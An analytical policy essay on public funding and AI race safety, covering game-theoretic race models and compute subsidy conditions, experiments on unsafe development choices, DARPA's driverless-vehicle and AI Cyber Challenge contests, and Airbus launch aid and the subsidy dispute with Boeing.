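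They do not estimate θ. They mention 2022 research in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly with size, which would suggest a low safety tax. That is weak evidence about much more capable systems, or about dangers that ordinary tests of harmlessness don't cover. A ministry that hands out cheap compute without conditions therefore does not know whether θ is above or below the threshold.

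If the government can charge developers different prices for compute, a very large subsidy to one of them can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as the government likes. The others can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. But unless θ is low, the subsidy at first makes a safe outcome less likely, and it helps only once the gap between the developers is overwhelming. The result also assumes a fixed prize. A developer that wants a better system for its own sake will keep putting compute into performance after its rivals have dropped out. A national champion also has to be far ahead of foreign rivals as well as domestic ones, which few governments can afford. A moderately generous subsidy to one champion may therefore be worse for safety than no subsidy.

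Subsidising the most responsible developer does not reliably make the race safer. When one developer correctly believes that safety is difficult and its rival believes it is trivially easy, subsidising the first is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only moderately, the subsidy can increase the risk, because the less cautious rival neglects safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues also found that when developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, it is in many cases safer to subsidise the less fearful one, since the money relieves the pressure on it and the other would not neglect safety as much anyway. They checked these results for many combinations of parameter values, mostly with two developers, but did not prove them in general.

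### Attaching conditions to the compute

Jensen and colleagues leave the study of safety conditions on compute discounts to future research, but their equations can be used to work out what a condition could change. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 90 for performance and 10 for safety, and the government gives it 12.5 more. If there are no conditions and the developer keeps the same proportions, both uses grow by an eighth, and whether that makes the system safer depends on θ. If the developer must instead use at least a fifth of its total compute for safety, it uses 22.5 units for safety and still has 90 for performance. Because performance stays the same, the change in safety no longer depends on θ. With α = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by half.

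A subsidy of more than 12.5 units would make the developer faster as well as safer. A smaller one would slow it down, so the developer might refuse it. The government has to offer 20 units to get a quarter of the compute to go to safety, and 80 units to get half.

Conditions that cover only the donated chips are much weaker. If the government gives the developer 10 units that it may use only for safety, the developer can move 10 of its own units from safety to performance. The government would see every donated chip being used for safety, but the total amount of safety work would stay the same and the developer would get faster. To prevent this, a condition has to cover all the developer's chips, so the government needs information about chips it did not pay for. The government also has to decide what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably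 also makes it more useful.

Developers can also offset a safety requirement by taking compute from their customers. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories serve customers less and increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also governed the amount of research. In this model, a condition on safety work helps, but it needs to be paired with a condition on speed.

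Gan's model also suggests the effect of conditions that bind only one developer. If one of three laboratories slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment, because competitors in their model slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is too small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps. A strict government therefore has less influence on the overall risk if it funds one champion than if it funds most of the field.

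Governments can also tax unsafe development or subsidise safe development. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and others in which both policies reduce risk under some conditions, but only excessive taxes suppress useful innovation. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a form of conditional subsidy between rivals, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the risky technology. The leader is willing to offer this bargain if the laggard is not too close behind, so it is least likely in close races, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most dangerous.

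### The developer that is almost close enough

In the full-information model above, the second team never wins, because once capabilities are known it can't count on its rival having bad luck. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states whose knowledge grows by chance. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More powerful versions give a state a better chance of winning but are also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn how to deploy the same version more safely.

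The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance, and the risk is then lower than in a close race. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win has a reason to deploy early, before the leader pulls away. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. In such a race, funding a champion could improve safety if the champion draws level with its rivals, but reduce it if the champion only comes within reach of them. South Korea and Japan both hope to catch up with the leaders, so they could pass through this more dangerous stage. This conclusion depends on high enmity, though, and Stafford and colleagues expect an ally of the leader to take fewer risks than an adversary would.

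Safety research can also increase the total risk in their model. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent there is a safer equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader holds back too. Cutting the chance of disaster from 21 to 16 per cent per attempt can therefore raise the total risk, because both states then deploy versions they would have avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements only reduce the risk.

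In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races. They put 338 participants in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

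The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Participants were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the rival's last move. When a player had just chosen safely and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe. Being ahead made players more careful, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, so it is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title than a reader might expect. Every game had two players, so the experiment cannot show what effect a third would have.

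In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play the same race in groups of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between AI models. The agents also misjudged the state of the race and expected payoffs, and some changed their choices when the researchers reworded the same rules. These problems are a reason not to use such simulations to decide how many companies to fund.

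### When carelessness spreads by imitation

Developers may copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with methods from evolutionary biology, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In the model, an unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p.

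In a race short enough for the final prize to outweigh all other income, the payoffs depend on s, the speed of an unsafe team relative to a safe one, and p, the chance that a disaster leaves an unsafe team with nothing. If the prize per unit of time is 1, two safe teams get 1/2 each and two unsafe teams get s(1 − p)/2 each. An unsafe team facing a safe one gets s(1 − p), and the safe team gets nothing. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But if a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, unsafe play earns more on average as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3s). Between these limits, unsafe play spreads even though the teams would all be better off if they were safe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same limits. For s = 1.5, they are 33 and 78 per cent.

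Han and colleagues also model races with more than two teams. Repeating the calculation for five teams, with equal weight on every possible number of unsafe rivals, leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper limit to 94 per cent. A safe team among five gets a share of the prize only if the other four are also safe. A larger field therefore widens the range of risks in which the teams need an outside authority to restrain them.

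*Heterogeneous Settings* concludes that regulation is unnecessary outside the range. This conclusion holds only if the teams bear all the harm. When p is 30 per cent, unsafe development is better for the teams as a group, but a government may have good reason to intervene if a failure also hurts the public.

### How well the assumptions fit

These race models give the winner most or all of the reward, but today's market for AI models looks less concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* found a dozen suppliers on one platform that routes requests to many models, the largest with 19 per cent of usage. This is one platform at one time, and the rewards from a much more powerful system could be more concentrated. The assumption still has a large effect on the results. In Gan's model, halving how much an early arrival counts towards winning lowers the chance of catastrophe with three laboratories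 from 75 to 49 per cent.

The same is true between states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), if no disaster occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.85. If that level is the chance of avoiding disaster, two equally capable countries that both pause can each expect 1 − W/2. Racing would be worth only 0.85 even if it guaranteed victory over a country that paused, so a country has a selfish reason to break the pause only if W is above 0.3.

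Making AI safer does not always slow developers down or reduce sales. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, θ can be low or even negative, as with self-driving cars, because few people would buy an unsafe one. Competition then rewards care, and adding developers may make them more careful. Business customers also reward care in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. But customers pay for safety that they can observe and that protects them. Airlines want safe aircraft, yet this did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that developers have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace. A portfolio of competing developers may therefore produce reliable products and still neglect catastrophic risks.

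Information about rivals increases the danger in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied, which would be a reason not to publish the results of funding contests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and both risk disaster when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest alone can make them wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Hidden progress makes waiting harder to sustain, because a firm that stops waiting can build a lead before the other notices.

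Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond to what the other does. Real developers are closer to the second case. A funder could use this by requiring recipients to report what they have built but not yet released, which published benchmark scores do not reveal. But Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, and mutual restraint is probably harder to maintain among five.

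Most of these models also lack a regulator, and adding one does not automatically solve the problem. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an evolutionary model of users, developers and regulators, finds that regulation depends on users being discerning about whom they trust. The model does not fully include the race between companies. A government that funds AI to beat another country also has its own motive to go fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow their developers if they think other countries are not doing the same.

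Direct evidence on how competition affects laboratories' commitments is limited. According to the same report, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Bueno de Mesquita suggests a commercial reason for such appeals: a rule binding everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect a different reason, that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

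## DARPA's vehicle and cyber challenges

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and ran a contest for AI systems that repair software from 2023 to 2025. A team that failed in these contests usually lost only its own chance of winning, whereas most formal models of AI races assume that one team's disaster ruins everyone.

### Three races for driverless vehicles

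Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and it let DARPA award up to 10 million dollars a year in prizes. The first race, the Grand Challenge of March 2004, offered 1 million dollars for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. The best vehicle covered about 7 miles of the 142-mile route, so DARPA awarded no prize and announced a second race for 2 million dollars.

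| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Prizes paid | None | 2 million dollars | 3.5 million dollars |

Stanford University won in 2005 in just under seven hours, about 11 minutes ahead of the first of two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team. A team from Louisiana came fourth. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, needed a second day and missed the time limit. All but one of the finalists drove further than the best vehicle of 2004. In its report to Congress on the race, DARPA (2006) credits this progress to competition, but the teams also had 19 more months to work, and 35 of them had applied the year before.

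The third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a former air force base in California, where vehicles had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000, as Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports. Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania also finished. Officials spent the night after the race checking each vehicle's record against California's driving rules, so speed alone did not decide the winner.

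### What the public paid and what the teams paid

Running the 2005 race cost DARPA about 7.8 million dollars, and the prize made up the other fifth of the public money. Teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract and could use government-funded resources only if every team had the same access. Stanford's team had about 50 members and sponsors including Volkswagen.

DARPA did not add up what the teams spent. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members. If each member worked for three months at a rate of 100,000 dollars a year, the labour alone was worth 25 million dollars, about two and a half times DARPA's total cost. Individual teams could spend much less than that suggests. The University of Pennsylvania's team said it had built its 2007 vehicle for under 250,000 dollars. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) notes that a prize moves the risk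 of failure from the sponsor to the entrants. This saves the sponsor money, but society still pays for the vehicles that fail.

For the harder task in 2007, DARPA added development contracts. Teams could submit proposals for up to 1 million dollars each, and the government would receive limited licence rights to the technology they developed with the money (DARPA, 2006). According to WardsAuto's *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge*, 11 teams qualified for this funding and 78 others applied without it. The contracts could therefore cost up to 11 million dollars, three times as much as the prizes. They helped good teams that had no rich sponsor. The open track gave a chance to teams whose proposals the reviewers had rejected.

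### Containing failure

DARPA inspected the vehicles long before they raced. In 2005 its staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course with obstacles. Princeton's vehicle hit several trashcans in May, and DARPA left it out of the semi-final. The team passed a second visit three months later, according to its own account, PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*. The semi-finalists then went through an eight-day qualifying event, where they had to show that DARPA's remote emergency stop worked in their vehicle before they could attempt the test course.

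In the desert final, DARPA staff followed each vehicle in a pickup truck and could stop it by radio. The agency closed the area to the teams beforehand and revealed the exact route two hours before the start. It also set a speed limit of between 10 and 40 miles per hour for each section, so a team could not gain much by driving recklessly. Under the original rules, DARPA could change or interpret them at any time in its sole judgment.

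The Urban Challenge needed more protection because the driverless vehicles shared the road with 30 cars driven by professionals. DARPA fitted those cars with safety cages and fire systems, and laid more than four miles of barriers for the qualifying courses. By DARPA's account, the driverless vehicles hit one traffic car in eight days of qualifying. In the final, the Cornell and MIT vehicles collided at low speed, and officials stopped TerraMax moments before it would have driven into a building.

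The vehicles were nowhere near ready for public roads. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, made a rough estimate of their reliability after competing in the 2007 final. If failures happen at random at a rate of α per mile, the chance of completing x miles is e^(−αx). Five of 23 vehicles completed 132 miles in 2005, so

α = −ln(5/23) / 132 ≈ 0.012 failures per mile.

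In 2007, six of 11 vehicles finished the 60-mile course, which implies a rate of 0.010 failures per mile, or about one every 100 miles. American drivers averaged 1.1 million miles per injury and 69 million per death. Many of the robots' failures were harmless, such as getting stuck. But even if only one failure in 100 had injured someone, the robots would have caused about 100 times as many injuries per mile as human drivers.

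Racing pressure did little harm during the contests, mainly because DARPA had removed most of the ways it could. Skipping precautions helps a team win in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but in the desert it was likely to make a team fail an inspection or crash. The contests are poor evidence that rivals will provide safety measures themselves, because DARPA supplied the emergency stops, the supervisors and the closed course.

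### The race moves to public roads

The contests trained many of the people who later built the driverless-car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, started Google's driverless-car project in 2009 and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre. The next year it bought Otto, co-founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the DARPA races and then worked at Google. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets in 2017, and the two settled in February 2018. R&D World traces today's robotaxi companies partly to the contests, although nobody can know how quickly the field would have grown without them.

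DARPA could exclude vehicles from its contests, but it had no authority over later testing on public roads, which was up to the individual states. In December 2016 Uber began testing in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Strict states have less control over developers who can move their testing elsewhere.

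On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings, and it could not predict her path. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and, to avoid false alarms, programmed its own system to wait a second before reacting to an emergency.

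Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. A few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one, and that night the operator was looking at her phone. The board gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture.

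The investigators did not say that competition with Waymo had led to these decisions, so the crash does not prove that racing pressure caused Herzberg's death. It is stronger evidence about containment. DARPA had put a crew with a stop switch behind each robot, and the crew did not work for the team. In Tempe, Uber chose its own supervision, and the people sharing the road were members of the public rather than professional drivers in safety cages. The state government could still suspend Uber's testing, but did so only after Herzberg had died.

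### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA announced a contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. ARPA-H, DARPA's health-research counterpart, later joined as a partner. A semi-final in August 2024 reduced 42 entrants to seven, each of which received 2 million dollars, according to the security company Trail of Bits (2025). A year later Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won first place and another 4 million dollars. Trail of Bits came second and won another 3 million, and the security company Theori came third and won another 1.5 million.

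DARPA allocated more money for reaching the final (14 million dollars) than for doing well in it (8.5 million). It had moved further from a pure prize, towards paying for development before it knew who would succeed.

Entrants to the AI Cyber Challenge did not have to train large AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated 350,000 dollars in credits for teams to use their models in the final, and provided technical support (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the contest, found that about 94 per cent of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. No team used up its allowance.

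In the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. The teams found 54 and patched 43. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, counts 27 that engineers later reproduced. Some of the 27 were not security problems by the affected projects' own standards.

DARPA's figure of about 152 dollars per task counts any successful submission as a task, including an input that triggers a flaw or an assessment of a bug report, according to the presentation of the results. The presentation gives total spending on computing and models as 359,000 dollars, which comes to about 8,300 dollars for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. Neither the per-task nor the per-patch figure includes the cost of developing the systems.

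The scoring rewarded both speed and accuracy. A submission lost up to half its value as the deadline approached, and a team lost points if too many of its submissions were wrong. The accuracy penalty was only 6 per cent for a team that was wrong half the time on a challenge, but it put Trail of Bits in second place ahead of Theori, which had more points before the penalties.

Even so, the automatic tests missed many errors. Zhang and colleagues had two standard AI agents write patches for the same flaws, then asked experts to check the patches that had passed every test. Between 38 and 46 per cent were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying fault, and others introduced new bugs. For the more accurate contest systems, 16 to 21 per cent of patches were wrong.

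The final results also may not show which team had the best technology. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether a system kept running for six days. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits, whose system scored well early on and then stalled, probably because one very large program filled its disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Reliability matters to users, but if a ministry dropped teams because of one such event, a storage problem could easily lead it to drop its best researchers.

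### What became of the released systems

After the semi-final, DARPA (2024) announced that teams could accept the prizes and compete in the final only if they agreed to release their systems as open source. Four teams released theirs on the day of the results, and the other three followed. The condition gave DARPA leverage because it was simple, the teams wanted the money, and anyone could check whether they had met it.

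But the condition only required teams to publish their code, not to make it useful to others. In March 2026, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) explains that many depended on computing infrastructure that existed only for the contest. DARPA and ARPA-H had anticipated some of this and set aside another 1.4 million dollars in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into important software. Chin and colleagues built a common framework that can run the different systems on ordinary computers or in the cloud. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the framework in April.

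By then the work was producing results. Woeste reports that the FuzzingBrain team, which had come fourth, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers confirmed 43 of them. Team Atlanta used the new framework to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Most of these successes came from the original teams, so they are better evidence that the technology works than that outsiders have adopted it. In September 2026 DARPA chose Theori's subsidiary Xint to look for flaws in messaging apps used by the military, according to the company announcement *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026). The government is now a customer of at least one of the finalists and can again set terms for it.

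The release condition did not apply to the commercial models that the systems relied on. DARPA's contest let it enforce conditions on the seven teams, but not on the companies that supplied their models. Those models soon became much more capable. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability. Such skills help attackers as well as defenders.

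### Could a contest work for frontier AI?

The most obvious obstacle to a similar prize for frontier models is the cost of entry. A university could enter the Urban Challenge with a modified car, and a cyber team could rent the best models available. A team training its own frontier model would need far more money before it knew whether it would win anything. A prize of a few million dollars would attract only companies that were going to build the model anyway, and they could ignore the organiser's conditions and sell to customers instead. If the government paid the costs in advance, it would be running a funding tournament and taking on all the risk that DARPA's early prizes left to entrants.

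Judges would also find it hard to pick the winner of a contest between general-purpose AI models. The desert race had a finish line, and the organisers of the cyber contest knew which flaws they had planted, although experts still had to catch bad patches by hand. Judges can measure a general-purpose model's performance on chosen tasks, but they have no complete list of dangerous behaviours to look for. A contest that scored only what judges could measure would encourage developers to neglect the rest.

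Containing AI models would be harder still. A government could require contestants to test their models on isolated computers, much as DARPA kept its robots on a closed course. But while braking a robot makes it harmless, shutting down a model on one computer does not stop someone who has copied it from running it elsewhere. A developer may also use a new model for its own research before any judge has seen it. To have anything like DARPA's emergency stop, the organiser would need to control the computers running the model and notice the failure in time.

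Narrower contests avoid most of these problems. A government could plant known faults in AI systems, as DARPA did in ordinary software, and pay the teams whose tools found the most faults with the fewest false alarms. Entrants could use existing models, and the organiser could keep the test systems isolated. Such a contest would increase safety investment without adding another developer to the frontier race.

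## Airbus: one European consortium and its race with Boeing

DARPA's contests ended once the agency had paid the prizes, but the governments behind Airbus have helped pay for its aircraft for more than half a century. Politicians who call for an "Airbus for AI" usually mean that several countries should pool their industries in one consortium large enough to compete with the Americans. Pooling ended competition for public money among Airbus's European partners, but it also gave Boeing a rival backed by several governments.

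### Building the consortium

American companies dominated the airliner market in the 1960s, and no European manufacturer was large enough to challenge them alone. In 1965 the French, British and West German governments began studying a wide-body airliner together. Two years later they agreed to pay the full cost of developing it, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain pulled out in April 1969, but France and West Germany went ahead the next month. The British company designing the wings stayed on as a supplier. The aircraft, the A300, first flew in 1972 and entered service with Air France in 1974.

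The partners created Airbus Industrie in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run part of their business jointly without merging. Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft and coordinated the work, while its members designed and built the parts in their own factories. France's state-owned Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus began as equal partners. After Spain's CASA and then British Aerospace joined, the French and German partners held 37.9 per cent each, the British 20 per cent and the Spanish 4.2 per cent.

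Each country specialised in certain parts of the aircraft. According to American Compass (2023), a group that campaigns for industrial policy, France made the A300's cockpit, control systems and part of the fuselage, and Germany made other parts of the fuselage. Britain made the wings, the Netherlands their moving parts, and Spain the horizontal tailplane. Workers in Toulouse assembled the aircraft. This division made every partner hard to replace. It also made the owners Airbus's suppliers, so each had a reason to charge a high price for its parts even though all of them wanted a cheap aircraft. The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000, and Airbus became an ordinary company the next year. The three states still own about a quarter of it.

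### Who pays when an aircraft fails

Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, twenty years after it was founded. Governments covered much of the development cost of its aircraft with launch aid, a loan that the manufacturer repays mainly through a levy on each aircraft it sells. American Compass puts the total by 2018 at more than 22 billion dollars.

Suppose a new aircraft costs 12 billion euros to develop. The company pays 8 billion and governments lend it the other 4 billion. Each aircraft sells for 30 million euros more than it costs to build, and the governments take 11 million of that. If the company sells 500 aircraft, the governments receive 5.5 billion, which repays the loan plus 1.5 billion in interest. With an ordinary loan, the company would owe the 5.5 billion however many aircraft it sold. The table gives each side's profit or loss in billions of euros, ignoring the timing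 of payments.

| Aircraft sold | Company, with launch aid | Governments, with launch aid | Company, with an ordinary loan | Lender, with an ordinary loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −3.25 | −1.25 | −6.0 | +1.5 |
| 500 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 1,000 | +11.0 | +7.0 | +16.5 | +1.5 |

Launch aid is more like buying a stake in one aircraft than like lending. Taxpayers take on 2.75 billion euros of the company's loss if sales are poor, and they share the profit if sales are good, provided that the levy continues after the company has repaid the loan.

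The levy also affects the decision to stop production. If the company has to cut its prices and its margin falls from 30 million euros per aircraft to 8 million, each aircraft still sells for more than it costs to build. But after paying the levy, the company loses 3 million on each one, so it would rather stop. Governments that want to recover some of their money or keep the factories open then have a good reason to lower the levy.

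Something similar happened with the A380, the double-decker that Airbus launched in 2000 to challenge Boeing's 747. France lent 1.21 billion euros for it, Germany 942 million, Spain 376 million and Britain 530 million pounds, according to Bloomberg's *European Taxpayers Face Hard Landing From Airbus A380's Demise*. Together the loans covered about a fifth of the 18 billion dollars it cost to bring the aircraft to market. Airlines preferred smaller twin-engine jets, and in 2018 the governments agreed to easier terms that cut future repayments on Airbus's launch loans, mostly for the A380, by 1.2 billion euros. A year later Airbus announced the end of production. It expected governments to forgive about another billion euros, even though its 2018 profit had risen to 3.1 billion, according to DW's *Airbus scraps production of A380 superjumbo*.

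By then Germany had recovered only a third of its loan, according to DW's *German taxpayers may lose on A380 loan* (2019). Airbus had delivered 234 aircraft, so at a constant payment per aircraft Germany would have needed about 700 deliveries to recover all of it, but Airbus delivered only 251 in total. Its chief executive, Tom Enders, called the loans a "risk partnership" in which the states had knowingly put money at risk. He was right about the original contracts, which differ from a soft budget constraint because the governments had agreed in advance to share the losses. The 2018 concession is closer to a rescue because it came after the aircraft had started to fail.

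Governments can leave more of the risk with the company. The company had to repay Britain's launch aid for the A320, a much smaller aircraft, through both a levy and fixed instalments that fell due from January 1990, according to a minister in Hansard (1987), the record of the British parliament. The A320 sold very well. In Hansard (2001), the Conservative MP Gerald Howarth, who was claiming credit for an earlier Conservative government, said the aid was fully repaid, with interest, in December 1999.

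Launch aid would be harder to recover from an AI developer. Airbus has been selling versions of the A320 since the 1980s, whereas a frontier model may lose most of its customers to a better one within a year. To recover its money from sales, a ministry would probably have to charge the levy on all the developer's revenue rather than on revenue from one model.

### Did Europe get its money's worth?

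An early economic study by Baldwin and Krugman (1988), published about a decade after Airbus's first commercial success, judged the European support negatively. Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, had a longer record to work with and were more favourable. They calibrated a model of the airliner industry to the real market and simulated what would have happened without Airbus. They judged that the project was likely to pay off for Europe, mainly because Airbus won profits that American manufacturers would otherwise have earned.

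Airlines gained less than expected from Airbus's entry, because without it the American company McDonnell Douglas would have been a stronger rival to Boeing. Europe's gain also came largely at the expense of the United States. Worldwide, another manufacturer adds another set of development costs, and each manufacturer then builds fewer aircraft and learns less about building them cheaply. The results depend on a simulated history that nobody can observe, which is a weakness of every study of this kind.

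Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, instead studied a 1992 agreement between the United States and the European Community to limit subsidies for large airliners. The agreement capped launch aid at a third of development costs. Irwin and Pavcnik estimated how airlines choose between competing wide-body aircraft, and used this to work out the manufacturers' costs from prices and sales. They found that prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the agreement, consistent with a 5 per cent rise in the manufacturers' marginal costs. This suggests that subsidies had been making aircraft cheaper for airlines worldwide, at the expense of European and American taxpayers. Other things changed in the industry at about the same time, so the agreement may not account for the whole rise.

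They also simulated the arrival of the A380, which was still in development, and found that it could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market from the 747 but would take even more from Airbus's own aircraft. They foresaw at least part of the problem. When the A380 failed, the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, blamed competition from Airbus's smaller models, according to IEN's *Germany*.

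People who call Airbus a success point out that it overtook Boeing in deliveries in the 2000s and that Boeing would otherwise have almost no competition. Sceptics reply that survival after decades of subsidy proves little, because nobody knows what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Airbus is also the European project that people remember, and Works in Progress describes another state-funded jet, a short-haul one, that found few customers and collapsed when the aid stopped in 1977. It attributes Airbus's success mostly to close attention to what airlines wanted, which a consortium does not guarantee. Seabright's *National and European Champions* notes that by 2005 this success had led many observers, particularly in France, to propose the same model for other industries. But one success among several attempts is weak evidence that the next consortium will work.

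### The subsidy dispute

The 1992 agreement did not hold, and in 2004 the United States and the European Union each complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the other's support for its manufacturer. By Airbus's own account, the WTO found that European support had caused Boeing to lose sales and market share. The European case against American support for Boeing, including tax breaks, also succeeded in part.

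When a country loses such a case and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the other side to impose tariffs up to a fixed value of trade. Blenkinsop reports that it authorised American tariffs on 7.5 billion dollars of European goods in 2019, and European tariffs on 4 billion dollars of American goods a year later. The tariffs fell partly on makers of cheese, tobacco and spirits, who had nothing to do with aircraft. The first authorisation came 15 years after the complaints. By then Airbus had developed the A380, sold it for more than a decade and decided to stop making it, so the penalty came too late to discourage anyone from launching it.

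In June 2021 both sides suspended the tariffs for five years. In the text published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2021), each side "intends" to finance its manufacturer on market terms and to award research money through an open and transparent process. They also promised to work together against unfair support for aircraft makers in countries such as China, so a shared rival was one reason for the truce. But they set up no inspections, and the two trade ministers were to settle disagreements through a working group.

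The tariff suspension was due to end on 10 July 2026. The European Commission extended its side a few days earlier because the United States had not brought back its own tariffs, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026). On 29 June, the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced loans of 3 billion euros to Airbus for research and development, the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Boeing asked the US government to demand a "full accounting" of the terms, and the bank replied that this was a normal loan that carried interest, according to Reuters' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*.

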